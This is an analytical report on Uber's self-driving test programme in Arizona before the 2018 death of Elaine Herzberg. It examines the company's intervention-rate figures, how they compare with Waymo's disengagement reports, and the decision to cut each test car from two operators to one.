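# Uber's self-driving test programme before the 2018 Tempe death: intervention rates, internal warnings and what was done about them

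## Uber's test programme and the fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers is the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted an ordinary Volvo sport utility vehicle with an automated driving system, the sensors, computers and software that did the driving. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the system could not cope, but her reaction came too late.

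The fullest public account is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot regulate or punish.

### ATG and the move to Arizona

Uber started working on self-driving cars in early 2015 by hiring dozens of roboticists away from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to BuzzFeed News reporter Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. ATG kept its headquarters there. It was a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, and employed more than 1,000 people by the time of the crash.

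Uber was losing money every quarter, and self-driving cars would spare it the expense of paying drivers. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, called the cars an "existential threat" because a rival that had them could undercut Uber's fares. In autumn 2016 Anthony Levandowski, the fourth person to lead the programme in under two years, told engineers to have cars running in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel by January 2017. Engineers objected that this was too aggressive, and Uber settled for a trial with two employees in each car. Uber still wanted a driverless service, and by early 2018 it planned to open one in Arizona by December, according to Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*.

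Uber first offered the public rides in its self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016. In December it sent cars to San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing. When state regulators threatened to revoke the cars' registrations, Uber took them off the road. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that the next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona.

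Arizona required much less. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 executive order let companies test without applying to anyone. Its only condition on the automated driving itself was that a person, inside the car or elsewhere, should be able to direct the car if necessary. Unlike California, Arizona did not require companies to publish data on how their cars performed. These rules attracted other companies as well as Uber. Fortune (2018) listed Waymo (Google's former self-driving project), Intel and General Motors' Cruise among those testing around Phoenix.

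### How large the programme was

Published figures for the fleet and its staff differ, partly because they count different things. The NTSB counted 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors at the Tempe operations centre, or about 16 operators to each supervisor. CityLab, a news site about cities, reported about 400 operators and roughly 200 cars across all of Uber's test cities. FOX 13 Seattle's *Driving the Future* also gave a total of about 200 cars, but placed 100 of them in Tempe, compared with the NTSB's 40. *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018) reports that Uber dismissed 300 test drivers in Tempe when it shut down testing there in May 2018.

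The counts of operators are fairly consistent and show that well over half worked in Arizona. The counts of cars are harder to reconcile. If Tempe had only 40 cars, it had more than six operators for each, but keeping one car on the road day and night with a single operator takes only four to five people working ordinary weeks. The NTSB's figure of 40 may therefore leave out cars that ATG kept elsewhere in the area. The agency treated neighbouring Scottsdale as a separate test location.

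Uber's cars drove themselves about 5,000 miles a week at the start of 2017 and about 22,000 by early March, while the active fleet grew from 20 cars to 43, according to International Business Times UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. The total reached one million automated miles by September 2017, a year after the Pittsburgh launch, and two million by December. The second million took 100 days, according to *Uber's AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles* (2018), a press release from Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia reprinted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. That is about 70,000 miles a week, some fourteen times the pace at the start of 2017.

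Much of this driving was on the same streets. ATG had five test routes in the Tempe area, and by March 2018 its cars had made about 50,000 trips on the one where Herzberg died. If each trip was a full lap, they total about 560,000 miles. ATG had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, after more than 50,000 free rides, to concentrate on development and testing.

### What an operator did

ATG's system worked only on routes that staff had already mapped by manually driving a sensor-equipped car along them. On those routes it steered, braked, changed lanes and stopped at traffic lights without help, at up to 45 mph. ATG allowed it to drive at night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The operator switched it on by pulling up a red knob on the centre console and pressing a button behind the knob. Touching the brake, accelerator or steering wheel switched it off.

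From then on the operator's task was mostly to watch. ATG's procedures required operators to monitor the road and the system, with their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to take control in an emergency. They also had to log odd events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds. The operator was to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially dangerous and "Autonomy" if the car had merely behaved strangely. Until autumn 2017 a second operator in the passenger seat did the logging on a laptop. ATG then had the person at the wheel do the logging as well as the monitoring. Operators could be dismissed for using a phone while operating the car.

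Operators did not need a commercial driving licence. New operators trained for at least three weeks, first in the classroom and then on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including some who crossed outside a crosswalk. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test before they went out on public roads with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready.

Two former operators told CityLab that they worked shifts of eight to ten hours, often repeating one loop, with one scheduled half-hour lunch break. One of them, Ryan Kelley, said managers never set mileage goals, but some pressed him to cover distance and skip breaks. An Uber spokesperson answered that operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to. Both men had lost their jobs over safety infractions, and Kelley disputed his dismissal, which are reasons to treat their complaints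 with some caution. The long hours are not in doubt, though, since ATG's own limit was ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half hours at a stretch.

### The crash

Rafaela Vasquez, the 44-year-old operator, had worked for ATG since June 2017 and had completed this route, an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, 73 times in automated mode. At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March she was alone in the car and on her second lap, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. The car was travelling north on Mill Avenue at 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was walking across the northbound lanes from the central median, pushing her bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on.

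The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not brake hard. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car had slowed a little by then, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Herzberg died at the scene, and Vasquez was unhurt. The next day Uber halted its road tests in every city.

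### Terms

Uber uses *intervention* to mean a return from automated to human control, which regulators and other companies call a "disengagement". An example is an operator taking the wheel because the lane markings are confusing. It is unclear whether the term covers handovers towards the end of a trip. Uber told Anand that its count could include them, while International Business Times UK reported that the leaked figures left them out.

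A *critical intervention* prevents a likely collision or other harm, for example by braking for a cyclist when the car shows no sign of slowing. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, described the category as takeovers that kept the car from hitting a person or something costly. That is narrower than the "potentially hazardous" test for the tablet's "Critical" icon, so the two counts may differ.

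A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a car runs a red light without hitting anyone. Uber's internal reports confusingly classed an event as "harmful" if it might have injured someone, whether or not it did.

*Safety redundancy* means an independent layer of protection that still works when another fails, such as a passenger who shouts a warning when the driver has not noticed a pedestrian.

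A *precursor signal* is an event or measurement, even a minor one, that comes before an accident and helps show how likely the accident is or what might cause it. For example, if a company keeps catching its operators with phones in their hands, that is evidence of how likely an operator is to be looking away when they need to intervene.

### Timeline, September 2016 to March 2018

Some of the warnings have no single date because they concerned how the cars always operated. ATG's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent, was off whenever ATG's system was driving. ATG also recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over these months, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg.

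- 14 September 2016: Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, according to Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*.
- December 2016: On the first day of Uber's San Francisco trial, one of its cars ran a red light. Uber blamed the human driver. The *New York Times* reported in February 2017 that the car had been driving itself.
- 22 December 2016: Uber trucked its San Francisco cars to Arizona.
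- 21 February 2017: Engadget's *Uber's self-driving vehicles are picking up folks in Arizona* (2017) reported passenger rides in Tempe.
- Week of 5 March 2017: Operators in Arizona took control about once per mile, according to the internal report that Anand obtained. The previous week's tests had included one "harmful" incident.
- 24 March 2017: Another car failed to yield to an Uber test car in Tempe and struck it, and the Uber car rolled onto its side. It was in automated mode, as Morris (2017), in *Uber Suspends Arizona Self-Driving Tests after Crash*, reported. Uber paused testing for about 48 hours.
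- April 2017 to February 2018: ATG identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained nine.
- September to October 2017: ATG went from two operators per car to one, over the safety concerns of some employees.
- February 2018: ATG sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired operators could go home without penalty.
- 1 March 2018: Governor Ducey issued a new order that set terms for testing cars with nobody inside.
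- 13 March 2018: A manager in Uber's self-driving operation emailed senior colleagues a warning about the safety of the test cars.
- A few days before 18 March 2018: An Uber car in self-driving mode collided with another vehicle in Pittsburgh.
- 18 March 2018, 9:58 p.m.: The test car struck Elaine Herzberg on Mill Avenue.

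## How often drivers had to take over

ATG judged its cars' progress largely by how far they could travel before a person took control. It separately counted all interventions, critical interventions (which had a damage threshold of $5,000) and "bad experiences", such as hard braking or a jerk that might startle a passenger.

Arizona did not make companies publish these figures, so they come from leaks. The technology news site Recode obtained weekly figures for the whole fleet in early 2017, and International Business Times UK and *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) repeated them. The internal report that Anand obtained covered two Arizona routes in one week of March 2017. *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018), published days after the crash, drew on 100 pages of company documents and two people who knew the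 Phoenix operation. The last figure comes from the manager's email of 13 March 2018, which the news site Smart Cities Dive summarised.

| Period | Where | Event | Miles per event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Whole fleet | Any intervention | 0.9 | International Business Times UK |
| February 2017 and soon after | Whole fleet | Any intervention | 1.0, then 0.71 | International Business Times UK |
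| Week ending 8 March 2017 | Whole fleet | Any intervention | 0.8 | Morris |
| Early February to 8 March 2017 | Whole fleet | Critical intervention | 125, 50, 160, 115, 196 | International Business Times UK |
| Mid-January 2017, then February | Whole fleet | Bad experience | 4.5, then 2 | International Business Times UK |
| Week of 5 March 2017 | Scottsdale Road | Any intervention | 0.67 | Anand |
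| Week of 5 March 2017 | Scottsdale Road | Bad experience | 2 | Anand |
| Week of 5 March 2017 | Arizona State University loop | Any intervention | 1.3 | Anand |
| Week of 5 March 2017 | Arizona State University loop | Critical intervention | None in 449 miles | Anand |
| Week of 5 March 2017 | Arizona State University loop | Bad experience | 7 | Anand |
| March 2018 | Arizona | Any intervention | Struggling to meet a target of 13 | Wakabayshi |
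| 13 March 2018 | Test cars generally | Driver takes control | 1 to 3 | Smart Cities Dive |

### The figures for March 2017

In the week ending 8 March 2017, 43 cars drove themselves 20,354 miles, according to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (2017). At 0.8 miles per intervention, operators took over about 25,000 times, or almost 600 times per car. Most takeovers were minor, made because lane markings were unclear or the weather was bad. Only about one in 245 was critical, but by ATG's count, operators still kept a car from hitting someone or doing expensive damage just over 100 times that week.

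The average distance between critical interventions was 125 miles in early February, fell to 50 a week later, and then went to 160, 115 and 196. Published accounts disagree about the fleet's mileage in early February, but even at the lowest figure, 5,000 miles a week, the drop from 125 miles to 50 means critical interventions rose from 40 to 100. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a rise, so something else must have changed from week to week, perhaps the software, the routes or how readily staff called an event critical. Nobody outside ATG can tell which from the averages. News reports rounded the last figure to 200 miles, and Morris took it as a significant improvement, but one good week after such large swings is weak evidence of progress.

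Of the two Arizona routes, the cars did worse on Scottsdale Road, a straight, multi-lane stretch of 24 miles where Uber was not yet carrying customers. On the loop at Arizona State University, where the cars made 128 trips with passengers that week, they averaged 1.3 miles per intervention, 15% better than the week before. ATG's report noted "strong improvement" on the loop, including the 449 miles without a critical intervention. That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because at the fleet's average of one critical intervention per 196 miles, we would expect two or three in 449 miles, and there would be none by chance about one time in ten.

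Later coverage misreported several of these numbers. Few, if any, of the 20,354 miles were driven in California. The Loop (2017) quotes Recode's opening, which places the cars in Pennsylvania, Arizona and California, and Uber had pulled out of California in December and sent only some cars back in March. CityLab gave the 0.67 figure for a loop in Tempe, but it is for Scottsdale Road. An earlier version of the same article dated the data to March 2018, which would have meant a takeover every two-thirds of a mile in the month of the crash. Anand converted the two Arizona figures into a single rate of 1.49 interventions per mile, but that rate is for Scottsdale Road alone, and the loop's was about 0.77.

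SiliconANGLE garbled a definition by listing accidental, end-of-route and early takeovers as things that operators intervened to prevent. It is far more likely that ATG left all three out of its count of takeovers, as International Business Times UK reported it did with the first two.

### Thirteen miles, or one to three

The March 2018 figure of 13 miles per intervention was a target. Wakabayashi reported that Uber was struggling to meet it in Arizona, so its cars presumably averaged fewer miles between interventions, though how many fewer is unknown. Boing Boing (2018) mistakenly reported the target as the cars' actual average.

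Robbie Miller, the operations manager who sent the email of 13 March, put the distance between driver takeovers at one to three miles. He was arguing that the programme was unsafe and may have picked a stark number. His figure is still consistent with the target of 13 miles, and if it is right, the programme was falling far short of that target.

Different definitions could account for some of the gap. If Miller counted every return to manual control while ATG left out accidental, routine and early takeovers, one takeover every three miles could become one every 13, provided ATG excluded about three-quarters of them. Going from one mile to 13 would require excluding more than nine in ten. But International Business Times UK reported that ATG was already excluding such takeovers in March 2017. If so, its cars averaged only 0.8 miles between the takeovers it counted then, and the exclusions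 alone cannot explain a figure near 13 miles a year later.

A change in drivers' instructions could have raised Uber's miles per intervention even if the software stayed the same. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* relays the *New York Times*'s account of two groups of test drivers in the Phoenix area. One group put the cars through "stress" situations that would have ended in a crash if nobody had stepped in. The other carried customers, and Uber encouraged its members to take over early to spare passengers a sharp turn or hard braking. Uber later merged the groups and switched much of its fleet from carrying passengers to covering miles, according to CityLab. By the time of the crash, ATG expected an operator in an emergency to intervene only when a collision was imminent, according to the NTSB. Drivers who are no longer asked to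 smooth the ride take over less often, so some of whatever gain ATG made between the two Marches may have come from the change in instructions.

The takeover rate also depended on the route. A former operator who had worked the Tempe loop where Herzberg died told CityLab that an hour or two could go by without a takeover. The NTSB's record of the crash trip is consistent with this. Vasquez had passed the same section of Mill Avenue about 23.5 minutes before the crash, so she averaged nearly 29 mph over the 11.2-mile loop. Her last takeover came 19 minutes before the crash, or about nine miles at that speed. If takeovers happened at random once every three miles, a gap of nine miles would occur about one time in 20. At one per mile, it would almost never occur. The loop was probably easier for the cars than most of the driving Miller had in mind. Alternatively, Vasquez, who was often looking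 down, may have missed some errors that an attentive operator would have corrected.

At 20 to 30 mph, an operator who takes over every 0.8 miles does so about every two minutes. On Miller's figures, the interval is two to nine minutes. At ATG's target of 13 miles, it would be 26 to 39 minutes, or less than one takeover per lap of the Mill Avenue loop. People find it harder to stay alert when they are rarely needed, so meeting the target would have made the operators' job harder even though the car was better.

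### The comparison with Waymo

Reports after the crash compared Uber's 13 miles per takeover with Waymo's nearly 5,600 in California in 2017, a ratio of about 430 to one. Cruise had reported more than 1,200 miles. Uber was behind, but the ratio is nearly meaningless because the companies counted different events.

Waymo's and Cruise's numbers come from the annual disengagement reports that California then required. Under the legal definition given in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement with a test driver aboard was a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take over at once. Companies decided for themselves which takeovers met that test. According to Harris in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo simulated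 what the car would have done if the driver had not taken the wheel, and reported the takeover only if the car would have done something unsafe.

For the year to November 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in about 636,000 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. In the same filing, which Anand quotes, Waymo said that its cars left automated mode "many thousands" of times a year and that the vast majority of these events were routine, but it gave no exact number. If the number was between 5,000 and 10,000, Waymo's drivers took over every 64 to 127 miles. That is 80 to 160 times Uber's 0.8 miles, compared with about 6,400 times if only the reported disengagements are counted.

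Serious events make a better comparison, since ATG counted those separately. Waymo calculated that nine of its 124 disengagements would have ended with the car hitting an obstacle or another road user, or roughly one every 70,000 miles. ATG's nearest equivalent is the critical intervention, which happened once every 196 miles in its best reported week, about 360 times as often. If ATG's critical interventions are compared with all 124 of Waymo's reported disengagements, the factor falls to 26. Uber was far behind on either measure, but it is hard to say where between 26 and 360 the true factor lies, because ATG's category included collisions that were merely likely and Waymo's nine depend on its own simulator being right.

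Differences in roads do not fully explain the gap in intervention rates. Morris pointed out that many of Uber's miles were in urban Pittsburgh, which is arguably harder than a California highway. That is a reasonable point about the fleet average, but it does little to explain the rate on Scottsdale Road, a straight road where drivers had to take over most often.

Other companies' filings offer a more useful comparison. The car-parts maker Bosch reported over 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles in 2016, or one every 0.68 miles, almost exactly Uber's rate on Scottsdale Road. Mercedes had one almost every mile in 2017, according to The Robot Report. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris that low mileage with many disengagements suggests that engineers are occasionally using a local car to collect data for a particular project. Cruise's rate started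 at more than 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015, when it drove less than five miles, and fell below three per 1,000 by September 2016.

Uber's intervention rate was normal for software at an early stage, but its mileage was unusually high. In one week of March 2017, ATG drove about 20 times as far on public roads as Bosch drove in California in a year, and its drivers had to take over about as often per mile.

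When Herzberg died, Uber had no official California figure to compare with these. The company had said it would not have to file a disengagement report until January 2019, according to The Robot Report.

### Whether the rate measures safety

After the crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab that miles per intervention did not show how safe the company's testing was overall. That is largely correct, though it was also convenient for Uber. When a person supervises a test car, the risk to other road users is roughly the rate at which the software makes dangerous mistakes multiplied by the share the operator misses. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 200 miles. The intervention rate would be almost the same whether the operator caught 99 out of 100 of these mistakes or 999 out of 1,000. But in the first case there would be a crash every 20,000 miles, or about one a week for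 ATG's fleet in March 2017, and in the second there would be one every 200,000 miles, or about one every ten weeks.

The takeover count also looks better when operators stop paying attention. An operator who is looking at a phone while the car drifts towards a kerb does not take over, and the miles count as trouble-free unless the car hits something. In the Tempe crash, Vasquez's steering at the last instant switched off the automated system, so a simple tally would include Herzberg's death as one more intervention.

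Takeovers prompted by the car's alerts are also a poor test of the operator. The NTSB found that nineteen minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging and Vasquez took control three seconds later, so she could respond to an alarm. In the crash on Mill Avenue, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and until then avoiding the crash depended on her noticing Herzberg without one. A high count of interventions can include many takeovers prompted by alerts and be almost no guide to whether an operator will notice a hazard unprompted.

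The rate is better evidence about the software. Walker Smith warned Anand against drawing conclusions from a single week, and thought the March 2017 figures showed operators regularly stepping in out of caution, often when no accident was likely. He was firmer that removing the operators would require far better figures, achieved consistently. He also doubted that the rate of bad experiences compared well with human driving, since few people have a viscerally bad moment every ten miles. A year later, Uber was preparing for its driverless service while its cars were struggling to go 13 miles without help. Whatever ATG left out of that count, the software was immature, and the safety of the tests depended heavily on the person at the wheel.

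*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) sets out a safety case for testing self-driving cars on public roads, meaning a structured argument that the testing is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover both the failures that developers expect and how well human supervisors cope in practice with failures of that type and frequency. ATG's intervention figures are relevant only to the failures.

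Koopman's *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020) argues that publishing the number of takeovers makes testing more dangerous. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt reports more takeovers than one that tells them to be more lenient with the car. The count will probably also rise if a company starts testing in the rain or trains its drivers to be more careful. The easiest way to keep it low is to drive round an empty block at four in the morning. Koopman imagines a driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because nobody is about and a takeover would raise the count. He also objects to leaving out takeovers where a simulation finds no collision, because a car that would have missed a pedestrian by an inch then counts as having done nothing wrong. These cases are hypothetical, and he accuses no company of them.

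ATG did have incentives of the sort he describes. It had a numerical target, and its Arizona staff had to prepare a demonstration for Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to visit in April 2018. Khosrowshahi had replaced Kalanick as chief executive and had considered closing the self-driving programme. According to Jalopnik, the staff wanted to drive him through difficult conditions without a single intervention. This is evidence of pressure, but it does not establish that any operator held back from a takeover to protect the number. The lower figure in Miller's email suggests, if anything, that operators were still stepping in often.

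The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports Miller's later view that focusing on how many miles a fleet covers does little except make the public less safe. By then he was chief safety officer at a company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks, so he had a commercial reason to criticise driverless programmes, but his argument is close to Koopman's.

### California drops the count

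California no longer requires the reports that made the comparison with Waymo possible, though its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was still publishing them in early 2026. The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* presented the reports for 2023–24, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) presented those for the year to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. In the second release, the DMV warned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although newspapers had been using them to compare companies for years.

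On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and companies no longer had to file disengagement reports. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and objects that the old rule made companies report any switch out of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is hard to reconcile with the old legal definition, which covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, and Waymo had not applied the rule that way. If the regulator and the company with the most test miles read the requirement so differently, the figures could never have been a sound basis for ranking companies.

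The replacement is narrower. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report every month each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must give the time, place and cause, and must report the event regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. This last requirement rules out the method Waymo used in 2016. Companies testing with a driver must also report their automated miles every month, along with hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second. These duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, which is late August 2026 if the period runs from the day of adoption.

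These measures probably would not have exposed the problem in Tempe. The NTSB recorded that ATG's system reported no sensor or system failure on the crash trip. The system was running normally but misjudged what it detected. An operator who takes over to correct such a misjudgement may not be responding to a "malfunction" as the rule defines it, although the definition includes degraded performance. The braking reports will pick up cars that stop hard for no good reason, but the car that hit Herzberg barely slowed.

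Researchers and local officials have proposed other measures. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, want to judge automated cars by their crash rates and point out that federal crash reports lack the mileage data needed to calculate them. Crash rates suit a company with a large fleet in service, but are less useful for supervising a test programme, where the measure is supposed to help prevent serious crashes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority would keep disengagements in a reduced role. Under its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, companies would earn permission for each stage, from testing with a driver to full commercial service, based on a combination of measures that includes collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews.

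UC Davis' *Safety Metrics*, a project on automated trucks, comes closest to covering what was missing from ATG's figures. Its proposed measures include how often takeovers succeed and how often drivers fail to acknowledge an alert. To calculate a success rate, a company has to find the occasions when the driver should have taken over and did not. Intervention logs don't include these, so someone has to review the recordings of the road and the driver.

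## The change from two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators, one of whom was responsible for catching the software's mistakes. The other, whom ATG called an "event tagger", sat in the next seat and used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual in the street or in the car's behaviour.

Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), a feature about Vasquez, describes how pairs of operators were supposed to work in the early months. The driver called out what was ahead, such as a cyclist, a pedestrian on the left or a stop sign, and the tagger checked the laptop to confirm that the system had detected it. When the car made a mistake, the driver took control and the tagger wrote up the problem. The routine tested the software and also made the driver keep looking for pedestrians and name them aloud, but the tagger was not watching the road while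 checking the laptop.

The tablet that replaced the laptop covered Volvo's dashboard screen. It showed the route and let the operator tag three sorts of event: something outside, such as a stopped school bus, odd behaviour by the car, or an equipment fault. While the car was moving, only tags that took one or two touches were available. ATG told operators to tag an event as soon as they safely could, and to pull over or finish the route before reporting a takeover to a supervisor. Uber's Sarah Abboud told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that operators could enter their explanation at a stop sign or a traffic light. According to the spokesperson who talked to CityLab, staff could get the rest from the car's logs once it was back at base. The tablet and logs handled the note-taking, but a driver working alone had nobody to call hazards out to.

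### Why ATG merged the jobs

ATG merged the two roles in September and October 2017. Vasquez had begun training as an event tagger, and ATG switched her to sole-operator training on 25 October. She had been working alone for less than five months when the crash happened.

ATG told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road, and that the tablet had made logging simple enough for one person. While the cars were still running, Abboud had similarly said that Uber was building cars every day and could put one person in each "rather than hiring on a ton more". Some employees told Wired they had understood that Uber made the change because the technology was improving, and others that it wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber told the magazine that cost was not a factor.

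Hiring fewer people saves money, so Uber's denial is hard to take literally, but the saving was small. Wired reported that the fleet was driving 84,000 miles a week in late 2017 and that operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour. At average speeds of 20 to 30 mph, that mileage would take 2,800 to 4,200 hours a week, so a second person in every car would have cost roughly $3 million to $5 million a year in wages, at a time when ATG was spending hundreds of millions.

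Managers' desire to log miles faster is a more convincing motive for the change. Tempe's 254 operators could have kept all 40 of its cars on the road around the clock if they worked alone, but only 25 to 30 if they worked in pairs. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, recalled "pretty purposely outrageous goals", and other employees remembered leaders telling operators to "crush miles".

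Spreading the same staff over more cars raises the risk to the public even if a lone operator is as reliable as a pair. Twice as many miles means about twice as many dangerous mistakes for operators to catch. If operators are also less reliable alone, the two effects multiply.

At about the same time, around October, Uber took steps to get a ride service running "as quickly as possible", according to the *New York Times* report summarised by Matousek in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free*. ATG also stopped carrying passengers, so within about two months a car that had held two employees and sometimes members of the public might hold only one person.

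An Uber spokesperson told Matousek that the company had moved to one person in most cars "slowly" and still used two for tests needing detailed feedback from inside the car. Abboud said that pairs also tested new hardware and software. In a statement quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday's fatal crash*, Uber said it had delayed the start of solo driving to allow more training and let drivers get comfortable with the role.

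Barentine, who had to retrain the operators, remembered the change less happily. "All my colleagues in learning development were very uneasy," he told Wired. He said solo drivers would typically test only the more mature versions of the software, partly so that they would not have to take over too often. Uber may well have delayed the start, but two months is a short time to change the working routine of several hundred people.

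### Was the second seat a safety role?

Some employees told managers at the time that operators working alone would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving, according to two people familiar with the operation who spoke to the *New York Times*. It is unclear how many employees complained or how senior the managers were. The kind of lapse they warned about occurred about five months later, when an operator working alone failed to watch the road before the Tempe crash.

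After the crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab that keeping the car safe "is and always has been" the job of the operator behind the wheel, and that the second operator, in the passenger seat, took notes.

ATG's written rules support this. The title "event tagger" describes a clerical job. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe banned phones "in the left seat", and the phone policy applied to whoever was driving. If Uber had been counting on the person in the right seat to watch for pedestrians, it would presumably have banned phones there too. The press sometimes described the job differently. The Verge's report on the February 2017 launch in Tempe, in a copy on techyes.pages.dev, called the two employees in front "safety drivers", but the phrase was the reporter's.

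The two former operators who spoke to CityLab said the second person had kept the car safer, whatever the job description. Ryan Kelley said his partners watched the pavements for anyone about to run into the road, and gave the driver someone to talk to. He said it was harder to concentrate on the job alone than on driving a taxi or a long-distance truck. Some nights, hours into a shift, he did not trust himself in the car. His former colleague from Tempe also thought Uber had removed the second person too early. Both men still put much of the blame for the crash on Vasquez.

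Both accounts can be true, because Uber was describing the duties it had assigned and the operators were describing what happened in the car. The operators' account matters more for the decision to merge the jobs. Uber's spokesperson said that the company made the change "after testing", which had satisfied it that it could get the second person's notes from the logs. Uber did not say that it had also tested whether drivers would pay less attention.

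ATG could have compared how long drivers looked away from the road with a colleague beside them and without one. Its cars already had cameras facing the driver when it still used two operators per car, and many cars drove the same loops week after week. When Uber brought the second operator back after the crash, it made watching the road part of the job.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made logging easier, but found that a sole operator had more to do than the driver in a pair, because the same person now had to watch the road and make the notes. Using the tablet meant occasionally looking away from the road.

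The extra work does not explain this crash. Vasquez told investigators that she was attending to the tablet just before it, but the tablet's records show that she last used it more than 19 minutes earlier and that it required no action from her after that.

In the NTSB's view, a second operator could have spotted a hazard and acted to prevent a crash, and also reminded the driver what the job required. Removing that person took away a layer of safety redundancy from a car that had already lost others, including Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The NTSB thought the change did more harm because ATG supervised its operators so poorly. With no colleague in the car and supervisors who seldom checked, an operator could stop watching the road without anyone noticing.

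The NTSB found that the change from two operators to one reduced redundancies "that would have minimized the risks" of testing on public roads, but it did not say that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. Its statement of probable cause, which does not mention the number of operators, attributes the crash to Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and lists ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors.

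### Would a second person have prevented the death?

Raj Rajkumar, who led self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon, told CityLab that the lack of a second operator was a problem. He calculated from speed and distance that Herzberg might have lived if the operator had seen her even half a second sooner.

Rajkumar made that estimate within days of the crash, before the NTSB published the car's data. Half a second looks optimistic given those data. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it. If she had looked up, steered and braked half a second earlier, she would have started to steer half a second before reaching Herzberg and might have swerved around her, but she would still have braked too late to stop.

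Stopping required much more warning. Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so it would have needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph. It was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact with 1.2 seconds to go, so full braking had to begin slightly more than a second before impact. The NTSB put the limit earlier, at about two seconds. It seems to have allowed the full 2.1 seconds the car would have taken to stop, although a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed.

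A second operator in the passenger seat would have had about one second to see Herzberg, understand the danger and get Vasquez to look up in time to stop. Vasquez took about 1.7 seconds from looking up to braking, so she would have had to look up nearly three seconds before impact. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane next to it, and the NTSB considered that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg before then. A second operator who was reading a screen would probably have been too late.

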